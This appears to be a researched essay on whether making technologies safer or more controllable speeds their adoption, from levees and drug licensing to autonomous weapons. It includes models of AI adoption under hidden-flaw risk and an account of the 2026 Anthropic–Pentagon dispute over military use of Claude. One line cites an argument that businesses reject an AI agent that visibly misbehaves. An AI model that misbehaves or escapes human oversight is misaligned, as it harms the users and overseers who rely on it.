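They may not be right. Early records of mining deaths were patchy, so the first figure is probably too low. The coalfield was also growing, and the risk per tonne of coal may hardly have changed. The lamp also had faults. A strong draught could blow the flame through the gauze, and the light was so dim that miners were tempted to open the lamp. Some owners relied on lamps when they should have improved the ventilation, which is crowding out rather than risk compensation. It is well established that the lamp opened up dangerous seams, but much less certain whether it caused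 more deaths than it prevented.

### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. The land becomes safer and more valuable, so people build on it. If the river ever rises over the levee, it floods a town where there used to be fields. Geographers call this the levee effect. Gilbert White, an American geographer, argued in the 1940s that flood losses depend as much on where people choose to live as on the river.

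Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from 10% a year to 1%, and the number of houses behind it grows from 100 to 1,500. The average number of houses flooded each year rises from 10 to 15, and the damage now comes from a flood that hits 1,500 houses once a century on average, instead of one that hits 100 houses once a decade. A town that had learned to cope with the smaller floods may have no plan for a disaster of that size.

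Planners sometimes count on this growth. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the US Army Corps of Engineers justified new flood defences for the area mainly by the development they would allow. Builders then put up thousands of houses on low ground in the east of the city. When defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about four fifths of New Orleans and more than a thousand people died in Louisiana.

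Growing towns are more likely to get levees, so finding more houses behind levees does not prove that levees attract building. In 2023, Meng Ding and colleagues compared the rate of building before and after levees went up across the contiguous United States, and found that cities spread onto flood plains faster afterwards. This is good evidence that protection attracts building, but it does not settle whether total losses rose, because levees also hold back many smaller floods. The houses behind them also have value in all the years when they stay dry.

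### Flying more often and more safely

Airlines also attracted many more customers as they became safer, but total deaths fell. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, and a colleague estimated the chance of dying at about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Risk per boarding fell about fortyfold while passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold, so deaths fell to about a quarter of their earlier level.

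Annual deaths from flying rose in its early decades and peaked in the early 1970s. This fits the U-shape in Trammell's model, although safety was only one reason flying grew. Jets also made journeys shorter, fares fell and people became richer.

Travellers may still have flown much more because it was safer, but safety improved by more than flying increased. Pilots had little reason to take less care, and airlines and regulators forbid most of the shortcuts pilots could take.

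### When people give back the gain

These cases mostly fit Trammell's prediction that people compensate most for added safety where danger was keeping them from a big reward. People with seat belts still have to stop at red lights and wait behind lorries, so reckless driving would not get them home much sooner. The owner of a gassy mine had far more to gain, and cheap riverside land is a similar reward.

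When a technology is made safer, the new users it attracts can add more risk than existing users do by taking less care. There is a limit to how fast a driver with better brakes can go, but a levee can fill a flood plain with people who would never have lived there without it. A study that looked only at how carefully existing residents behaved would miss the risk added by new ones.

The share of a safety gain that people offset by taking more risk is not fixed. A traffic-safety chapter from Science Serving Society recommends the term "human behavior feedback", partly because "risk compensation" suggests a narrower range of responses than the evidence shows. For example, Cohen and Einav considered whether seat belts might remind drivers of danger and make them more careful. Some of their early results suggested this, before they corrected for the reasons people wear seat belts.

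Gradual changes in behavior are the hardest to measure. If drivers slowly became careless after a seat belt law, the law's benefit would shrink over time. Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit of strict laws grew. Occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the first year and about 9% lower after four years or more, with no significant rise in deaths among people outside cars. This is good evidence against drivers slowly becoming careless, at least over a few years.

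We would learn little from applying the same test to a levee. Houses go up over decades, during which the climate, the river and the local economy may all change. Disasters are also too rare for counting them to be informative. In the example above, there is a 74% chance that no flood will come over the levee in its first thirty years. People in most such towns would therefore see no flood in that time and conclude that the levee had worked perfectly, even though their expected losses had gone up by half.

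## Do safety rules and liability slow a hazardous technology or help it spread?

Carmakers could keep selling cars as long as they fitted the equipment the government required, but the rules for drugs, nuclear reactors and genetic engineering could keep a product off the market or stop an experiment. Rules like these slow a technology by making each new product more expensive and delaying its release. They can also help it spread, because people may refuse to buy, insure or live near something dangerous until someone they trust has checked it.

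Suppose a new medicine is worth $100 to a patient if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Half the medicines on sale are useless, and patients can't tell which. They will pay at most $50, so a company that needs $60 to make a genuine medicine won't enter the market. If a regulator then requires proof that medicines work, and the proof adds $20 to the cost, the rule creates a market, because patients will pay $100 for a medicine that costs $80. But if patients could already tell good medicines from bad, and the proof cost $45, the rule would destroy a market by raising the cost of a medicine from $60 to $105, which is more than patients would pay.

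Marc Law, an economist at the University of Vermont, writes that one reason to regulate food and drugs is that buyers cannot judge their quality. He also notes that rules can raise existing firms' profits by keeping out new firms and products, so a company may welcome a rule that slows its whole industry.

Liability, the duty to pay people one has harmed, can also help a technology spread by giving neighbours and customers less to fear, or slow it by discouraging inventors. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when it looked as if courts might extend liability for the implants.

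### Drug licensing after 1962

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed time. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market, but David Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that about 20,000 Americans had received it as an experimental drug. In 1962 Congress removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA power over tests on people.

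Drug applications became much longer. Parke-Davis, a drug company, submitted 430 pages for one drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, developing a drug cost $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Prices in general had not quite doubled over the same period.

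In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) examined how the law affected the supply of new drugs. He found that the number of drugs introduced each year that were based on a chemical nobody had sold before fell from an average of 41.5 in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

That comparison alone is weak evidence, because new drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. Peltzman therefore used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict introductions from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His equation accounted for the earlier fall and predicted that about 41 new drugs a year would have been introduced after 1962 if the law had not changed.

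Fifteen years of data are a weak basis for a forecast. The law's defenders also argued that chemists had used up the easy discoveries. Britain offers a test of this argument, because its chemists faced the same shortage but not the same law. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If it had kept its earlier ratio to Britain, it would have introduced more than twice as many drugs in the later period as it did. Peltzman thought even this understated the law's effect, because most of the British drugs came from firms that also sold in America, and these firms might abandon a drug entirely if American approval cost too much.

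Peltzman also suggested, in a footnote, that the law might have helped new drugs, because FDA approval could act as a certificate of quality that private testers had been unable to sell. Demand for new drugs would then have risen, perhaps by enough to outweigh the cost of the tests. But he found no strong evidence that each new drug sold more than before. Overall, he thought the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drugs would. In Seidman's summary, patients saved about $100 million a year on useless drugs, lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and lost another $50 million through weaker competition.

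These estimates depend on how many of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would soon stop prescribing a useless drug. Demand for the drugs introduced before 1962 had hardly fallen after four years, which suggested that few of them were useless. Seidman's account of the drug market casts doubt on this reasoning, because doctors learn little about a drug from their own patients without a large controlled experiment.

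Peltzman also used reviews by the American Medical Association, and deliberately erred towards calling drugs ineffective. He classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The law may therefore have screened out some bad drugs, although the numbers are small. Another 8 of the earlier drugs had cheaper or better alternatives. Even if all 16 should have been kept off the market, they made up a fifth of the earlier drugs, whereas introductions fell by three fifths.

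Peltzman's 1973 article leaves out the law's effect on safety. It also compares strict licensing with moderate licensing, under which patients already had some assurance that new drugs were safe, so the stricter rules could add less trust. The article gives good evidence that strict licensing slowed development, but it can't show how well drugs would have sold with no licensing at all.

*Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's question to later policies, finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines still ran trials with tens of thousands of people. The US government had also granted them protection from most lawsuits early in the pandemic.

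### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry had asked for similar protection in the 1950s. A 1954 law let American companies own reactors, but insurers had no record of accidents to base premiums on and would cover each reactor for only $60 million. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the industry, estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Manufacturers told Congress that they would leave the business unless it limited their liability.

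Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to buy all the insurance they could get, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped liability at the combined total of $560 million, which was 8% of the worst-case property damage.

Utilities ordered roughly 250 reactors over the next two decades. Private companies seem to have needed the liability cap before they would enter the industry, though orders also grew because the government paid for research and manufacturers sold some of the first large plants at a loss. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, would probably have been unable to complete two of its plants without the Act.

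The liability cap reduced what a reactor's operator stood to lose, like the insurance in Trammell's model, but didn't make the reactor safer. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap was worth about $22 million per reactor per year, but Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. Even if the smaller figure is right, the cap could still have had a large effect on whether companies entered the industry, because a company that can afford its average loss from accidents may still refuse to take a tiny chance of bankruptcy.

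Later safety rules made reactors more expensive to build. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the cost of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, after inflation, compared with 68% for coal plants. He attributed most of the increase to new safety requirements, and argued that regulators added them because, as the number of reactors grew, each one had to be safer to keep the total risk from rising. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, partly because builders had to redo finished work.

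Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of nuclear plant construction costs and attributed a smaller share of the increase to regulation. In their 2020 paper, they traced more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but only partly because of safety rules. Some of the supervision was there to satisfy regulators, however, so soft costs are hard to separate from the costs of regulation.

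South Korea's experience suggests that regulated reactors need not keep getting more expensive. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus estimated in 2016 that construction costs there roughly halved between 1971 and 2008, as the country repeatedly built similar plants. Critics replied that the Korean figures were unaudited and left out interest payments.

Orders for new nuclear plants in America had collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and plants cost too much. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, instead attributes the end of new building to safety fears after the accident. Gans also recounts that the industry came to rely on light-water reactors because the navy had chosen them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. Regulators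 then had to make power stations safe with a design that the industry had adopted for reasons other than safety.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. This recombinant DNA might let them make human proteins cheaply, but it might also create a new disease, especially as their usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off his own plan to insert DNA from a virus that caused tumours in rodents. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

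About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of it could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also graded host bacteria by how unlikely the bacteria were to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients missing from the gut and died in bile salts. For a host to qualify for that strain's grade, the foreign DNA could have no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. Scientists could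 trade one kind of containment for the other, so for some experiments with primate DNA they could use either a more secure laboratory or a weaker bacterium.

These controls were inconvenient because Curtiss's strain was hard to grow and few laboratories had the highest level of containment. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin took its experiment to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to meet the rules for human DNA. Genentech, a competitor founded in 1976, made human insulin first. It had built the insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules for synthetic DNA were much looser.

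But the NIH guidelines also gave scientists permission to go ahead. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. In 1977, after a panel of residents studied the question, the city allowed them under rules based on the NIH guidelines, with a few additions. Companies then knew what the city would allow, and the biotechnology firm Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1982. That same year the FDA approved the first drug made by recombinant bacteria, human insulin.

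Containment alone does not explain this growth, because the estimated danger was also falling. A scientific meeting in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. In 1979 researchers reported that a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious when they delivered its DNA inside bacteria. The NIH relaxed its rules in several steps, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. If the experiments had always been harmless, the guidelines had slowed them unnecessarily. But nobody knew that in 1974, and researchers did the mouse experiment in a high-containment laboratory, which let them investigate the danger before exposing anyone else to it.

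### When waiting pays

The biologists paused for less than two years, but a technology that affects the whole economy might justify a much longer wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology, such as AI, that any industry could adopt. It improves faster than the old technology but may have a hidden flaw that leads to a disaster. If the disaster happens, each industry using the new technology either switches back to the old one and avoids further harm, or can't switch back. The damage to an industry that can't switch back grows as the technology becomes more capable.

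Nobody knows at first whether the flaw exists. If it does, the disaster has a fixed chance of arriving each year, however many industries have adopted the technology. Each quiet year is therefore good news. If m is the initial probability of a flaw and λ is the yearly rate at which a flaw would reveal itself, the probability after t quiet years is

m × e^(−λt) / (m × e^(−λt) + 1 − m)

Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability that the technology has a flaw (m) at 20%, and the yearly rate at which a flawed technology causes a disaster (λ) at 5%. The probability of a flaw falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and about 3% after forty.

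An industry should adopt when

gain this year > p × λ × η × loss if stuck

where p is the current probability of a flaw and η (eta) is the chance of being unable to switch back. The loss covers all later years. Waiting costs an industry only the gain from the years it waits, and meanwhile p falls. The industries that would do the least damage should go first.

In one example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Half the industries would be unable to switch back to the old technology, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, the best adoption rate is about 3% of industries after twenty years, 29% after thirty and 78% after forty.

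If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, only 30% of industries should have adopted it after forty years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the damage grows faster too, and because the benefits keep growing, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of their total value. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. The long delay also partly reflects the choice of numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman value next year's output 4% less than this year's, and in their model adoption almost stops as the growth rate approaches 4%.

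In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each industry equal to the expected damage its firms don't bear would correct this. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each industry, it can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

### When use can be reversed

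The adoption rule multiplies the whole expected loss by η. If an industry can always switch back, η is zero, so the industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one, and the corrective tax falls to zero. A reliable way to undo adoption would therefore remove the reason for delay, even if a flaw were just as likely as before.

The following table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's formula and the slower of their two growth rates, but varies the chance of being stuck. It shows adoption after twenty years without a disaster, and what would happen if one then struck.

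| Chance that an industry is stuck | Industries using the technology | Industries stuck after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 22% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 78% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

When the chance of being stuck falls from 50% to 10%, so many more industries adopt the technology that nearly five times as many end up stuck. Further reversibility reduces the harm only once every industry has adopted the technology. This is the same dip as in Trammell's model, but here a planner who counts all the damage decides, and expected welfare rises throughout.

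In the model, switching back ends all the harm at once. With real technologies, some harm often continues after the switch, as when gas has already escaped from a chemical plant. An off switch is a good reason to adopt sooner only if people can survive and recover from the first disaster.

### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if no one adopts the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people learn about the danger by using the technology.

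In each of two periods, using the technology fully brings a benefit of 1, but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. The more people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and full use reveals it for certain. Without learning, the technology would be worth using only if the probability of harm were below 25%, since 0.25 × 4 = 1.

Suppose instead that the probability of harm is 30%, use is reversible, and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first. Full use has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the technology proves safe and people can keep using it, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Trying it therefore has an expected value of 0.43 overall. In this example, the technology is worth trying if the probability of harm is below about 39%.

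If use is irreversible, being able to learn about the harm later can lower or raise the level of adoption a planner should start with. With a 20% probability of harm, it lowers that level from full adoption to about 69%, in case the news is bad. With a 26% probability, it raises the level from zero to about 47%, because good news would justify full adoption later.

The realistic way to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a bacterium survives bile salts, but they can't easily test there what a new social media algorithm will do to millions of people who respond to one another. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article, proposes more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. Such experiments work only for harms that appear early and on a small scale.

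In Gans's model, measures that reduce the damage make the technology more attractive overall, but they also make it less valuable to find out whether it is harmful. Someone who has prepared well for an accident therefore has less reason to adopt early just to learn.

### Bans, taxes and liability

In his paper on the direction of innovation, Gans considers two competing technologies that may each turn out to be harmful. Suppose each successful round of research adds $10 million to what a technology produces, and a harmful technology does $15 million of damage. After one round, the harmful technology isn't worth using. After a second, it produces $20 million and is worth using. It can therefore make sense to put more research into a technology after learning that it is harmful.

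For this reason, Gans favours taxes over bans. A tax equal to the damage stops people from using the weak version but lets them use the improved one. A ban on research is even worse than a ban on use, because people can keep using the weak version but nobody can improve it.

Gans's argument depends on the damage staying the same as the technology improves. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main case, damage grows with capability and always exceeds what the technology produces, so further research could never make a harmful technology worth using. Gans's assumption seems reasonable for a factory process that gives off a fixed amount of pollution, but it is harder to defend for a technology that is dangerous because of what it can do.

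Gans also finds that liability often works better than a tax. He assumes that a government can tax only known harms, so a tax on one technology may push people towards another whose dangers are still unknown. Under liability, users of the second technology know they will have to pay if it turns out to be harmful, so they take that into account from the start.

The advantage of liability shrinks when companies cannot pay for the damage they cause. A company that has only the $10 million it earned from a technology cannot pay for $15 million of damage, so it ignores a third of the possible harm when it decides whether to go ahead. The Price-Anderson cap on liability lets reactor operators ignore damage above the cap, even when they could afford to pay more.

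## Do states give up weapons they cannot control?

In 1974 biologists paused their most worrying experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed once they had ways to contain the organisms they made. Governments have sometimes gone further and given up a whole class of weapons, and they said they did so partly because nobody could control the effects. If that was one of their real reasons, making a weapon more controllable removes a reason to give it up.

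### Nixon and biological weapons

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) declared that the United States would give up biological weapons. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He was less strict about chemical weapons: the country would never be the first to use them to kill or incapacitate, but it kept its stockpile. This is what one would expect if states decide which weapons to give up by whether they can control them, because a gas cloud disperses while an epidemic can grow.

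But the American weapons were more controllable than Nixon implied. Army scientists had mostly chosen diseases such as anthrax and tularaemia, which people can catch by breathing in the germs but rarely pass to one another. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American programme, reports that secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale.

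Officials had other reasons for giving up biological weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of declassified papers, records that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes. Most of the agencies saw little military use for biological weapons, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. Victims would fall ill only days after an attack, and wind and sunlight would affect how many did, so a general could hardly plan a battle around the result. This unpredictability is also a lack of control, but it makes the weapon less useful, so it would put off even a general who didn't care about epidemics.

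The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying he would respond to one with a nuclear strike. A country without nuclear weapons would have given up more by renouncing germ weapons.

According to the review in Issues in Science and Technology, American planners probably feared that hostile poor countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. By renouncing the weapons, Nixon could send the misleading message that they weren't worth having. The review also mentions the criticism he faced for using herbicides in Vietnam. His public statement is therefore weak evidence of his motives, since a president who wanted to discourage other countries might have described the weapons the same way.

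If this account is right, the United States was worried that it couldn't control who else would have germ weapons, even though it could make its own fairly predictable.

### The Soviet programme

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the secret order that recorded Nixon's decision, had required an annual review of American biological research, but nobody could make the Soviet Union accept a similar review.

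The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had broken the convention.

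Soviet scientists also prepared smallpox and plague. Both spread between people, so they fit Nixon's description far better than most American weapons did. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that planners intended the contagious diseases for distant targets. The distance may have made the risk seem acceptable, although a smallpox epidemic could still have spread back to the Soviet Union.

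At least two things could explain why the countries chose differently. Soviet leaders had little reason to trust an American promise they couldn't check. Leading biologists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, also told them that genetic engineering would make better weapons, and this advice brought money to Soviet biology. Neither reason depended on the weapons becoming easier to control.

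Japan continued its biological weapons programme until its defeat in 1945, even though the weapons had harmed its own soldiers. Its forces spread disease in eastern China in 1942, and a Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers had died as a result, though that number is uncertain.

### Poison gas

Armies kept using poison gas in the First World War even though the wind could blow it back at them. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, British troops released chlorine from cylinders and gassed many of their own men. Armies increasingly fired gas in artillery shells, which depended less on the wind, and this better control led them to use more gas as the war went on.

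Armies hardly used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Wind doesn't explain this well, because armies had already learned to work around it. In 1940, Britain even planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded.

Fear of retaliation explains more of states' restraint than lack of control does. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the report of Nixon's review, lists four wars in which armies had used lethal gas: the First World War, Italy's war in Abyssinia, Japan's war in China and Egypt's intervention in Yemen. In the last three, the victims had little or no ability to reply in kind. Germany, by contrast, did not use its new nerve agent in the Second World War, when it wrongly suspected that the Allies had it too.

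The political scientist Jeffrey Legro offers another explanation in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). He argues that most armies disliked gas, so they had not trained or equipped themselves to attack with it when the war began. This helps explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in 1945, when Japan could have done little to retaliate. Both explanations can be right, since an army that expects retaliation has less reason to prepare to attack with gas.

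### Landmines that switch themselves off

The ability to control landmines became an argument for keeping them. A soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine is usually far away when somebody steps on it, perhaps decades later, and it explodes whether that person is a soldier or a child. Engineers partly solved this problem by making mines that blow themselves up after a set time. These mines also need a battery to work, so if one fails to blow itself up, it stops working when the battery runs down.

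In 1996 governments wrote these features into an amended protocol on mines. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. An army may lay longer-lived mines by hand, but it must fence, mark and guard the minefield.

If an army scatters a million mines that meet this standard, up to 100,000 could remain after 30 days, and up to 1,000 could still work after 120 days. About as many would still work if the army had laid 1,000 ordinary mines instead. An army could therefore replace each ordinary mine with a thousand of the new ones without increasing the long-term danger, but people nearby would face a thousand times as many mines in the first days.

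In 1997 other governments agreed to ban all anti-personnel mines, including the self-destructing kind. Campaigners for the ban doubted that the new mines would work as promised. They also pointed out that people would still have to clear the ones that had switched themselves off, because nobody could tell by looking whether a mine was safe.

The 1991 Gulf War gave them some support. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. If the mines had worked as reliably as the Pentagon claimed, about a dozen would have failed to destroy themselves. A clearance company found nearly 2,000 duds in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

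The same report found that some American commanders had been reluctant to use mines at all because they worried about killing their own troops and blocking their own advance. Making the mines self-destruct didn't solve this, because they were most dangerous in the first hours and days, when the troops needed to move.

The United States never joined the ban. In 2004 George W. Bush decided to give up long-lived mines after 2010 but keep self-destructing ones for use anywhere. Barack Obama limited anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Biden still sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024, and his officials stressed that they needed a battery and would soon go dead. In December 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled Biden's policy and ordered a new one.

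Five European countries have since left the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Their governments now thought they needed mines more, although mines had not become easier to control. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, called bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded.

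Some American artillery shells carry 88 bomblets each, so a thousand of these shells would scatter 88,000. They would leave 880 duds if 1% failed to explode, and 8,800 if 10% failed, which is at the low end of what clearance workers have reported for older munitions.

The limit had allowed the military to keep cluster munitions on the understanding that it would make them safer, but the Pentagon did not get enough munitions that met the limit. In November 2017, a year before the deadline, it decided that commanders could keep using the old ones until it had enough replacements, and it set no new deadline.

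In 2023 Biden sent Ukraine cluster shells with an official failure rate of up to 2.35%, waiving a rule that limited the failure rate of exports to 1%. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave it.

Even this convention exempts some weapons that are easier to control. Its definition of a cluster munition leaves out weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. A manufacturer can therefore keep selling weapons that release bomblets if they meet these conditions.

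### Would an army use a weapon it can't trust?

Control of autonomous weapons depends on reliable behaviour from the start. US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The directive does not ban them, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean approving every shot.

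The 2023 version also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and must stop or request instructions if it can't. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, adds that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so it may be unclear which weapons the rules cover.

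Armed forces have a selfish reason to want such rules. An unreliable weapon may attack its own side, and soldiers who distrust it may refuse to turn it on. The commanders who avoided their own mines in 1991 acted in line with this reasoning. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about businesses, which have little use for an AI agent that visibly misbehaves.

States might also keep the weapon and use it more carefully. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, which can identify and fire at targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel recommended giving operators more control over the system, and the Patriot stayed in service.

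The main reply to the argument from trust is that an army will accept an unreliable weapon if the alternative is losing. Suppose a successful drone strike is worth 1 to a commander, and a strike on the wrong target costs 5. A remotely piloted drone succeeds 90% of the time and never hits the wrong target, so each launch is worth 0.9. An autonomous drone succeeds 60% of the time and hits the wrong target 10% of the time, so each launch is worth

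0.6 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.1

The commander will choose the remotely piloted drone. If the enemy jams the radio link so that the piloted drone succeeds only 5% of the time, the autonomous drone becomes the better choice, even though it is no more reliable than before.

Better control would lead the commander to switch to autonomous launches sooner. If engineers cut wrong strikes from 10% to 2%, each autonomous launch would be worth 0.5, and the commander would switch as soon as jamming pushed the piloted drone's success rate below 50%. Competition and control can therefore both increase the use of autonomous weapons.

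The Pentagon has begun to plan for this kind of pressure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI did not select or strike targets on its own and that a human was always involved in critical decisions.

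The guidance describes a possible future, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has accepted unreliable weapons. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons may also be changing. A presidential memorandum in June gave it 90 days to update them, according to Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the same report, *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By then the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over who should decide when a model was reliable enough for war. Anthropic had let the military use its Claude models on the condition that it not use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

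In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the military to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree.

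Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because AI was not reliable enough. In a statement that February, it wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. It had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic also called for proper oversight. Better control would have removed one of its reasons for refusing, but not all of them.

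Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the restriction on such weapons would have constrained the Pentagon little in the short term. The Pentagon said it objected because a supplier should not have a veto over military decisions.

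On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Tannenbaum explains in *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* that the designation rested on two separate laws, which is why two courts later reached different results.

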